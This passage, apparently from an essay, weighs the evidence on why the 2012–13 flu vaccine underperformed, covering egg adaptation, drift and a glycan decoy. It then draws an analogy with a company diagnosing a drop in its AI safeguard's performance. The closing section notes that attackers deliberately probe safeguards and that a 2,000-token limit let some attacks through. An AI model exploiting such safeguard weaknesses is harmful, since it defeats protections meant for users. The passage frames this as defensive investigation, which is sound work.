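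Those seasons had different viruses and mutations, and doctors and pharmacies did not assign the two vaccines at random. The team also has a commercial interest. Stein, Thanataveerat and colleagues (2025) describe the result as their own in a later comparison of the two vaccines, and some of them are employees of CSL Seqirus, which sells a cell-based vaccine.

*Estimation of Reduction in Influenza Vaccine Effectiveness Due to Egg-Adaptation Changes* (Ortiz de Lejarazu-Leonardo, Montomoli and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 83 publications and found no measurements of how much egg adaptation reduces vaccine effectiveness. Nine European experts consulted for the paper estimated the reduction at 4 to 16 percentage points, depending on the virus, and the reduction from drift at 5 to 20 points. These are informed opinions about the seasons from 2014 to 2019, and they can't establish what happened in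 2012–13.

Egg-based production could have lowered the vaccine's effectiveness even if the mutations did not. *An Egg-Derived Sulfated N-Acetyllactosamine Glycan Is an Antigenic Decoy of Influenza Virus Vaccines* (2021) starts from Cobey and colleagues' finding that sequence differences don't fully explain low effectiveness, and proposes another fault in the same process. A sugar from the egg ends up in the vaccine and draws antibodies to itself. A component can have more than one defect, so ruling out one doesn't show that the component works.

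The causes may also act together. Liu, Gross and colleagues at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention studied antibody responses to the vaccines of the 2016–19 seasons. In *Age-specific effects of vaccine egg adaptation and immune priming on A(H3N2) antibody responses* (2021), they conclude that egg mutations, people's immune histories and viral drift all affected the responses, and that these effects varied with age. For 2012–13, the fairest conclusion is that the vaccine strain was defective, that drift was probably not the main problem, and that nobody has established how much the defect reduced protection.

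### Where the analogy fails

Epidemiologists can't settle the question by repeating the season with a different vaccine. They can thaw old viruses and serum, but they can't expose the same people again, and next year's population will have a different history of infection. The company, however, can rerun January's safeguard on January's attacks and restore old components one at a time. If it finds a defect, it can usually measure within days how many attacks the defect let through, so it has far less reason than epidemiologists to stop investigating there.

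Another difference is that influenza mutations arise by chance, and those that help the virus evade immunity tend to spread, whereas people who attack an AI system can probe its safeguard, find a weakness and target it deliberately. The 2,000-token limit let through only four of June's attacks, but the attackers may not have known about it. The company should fix the limit even though it explains little of the drop, and should keep looking for what caused the rest.
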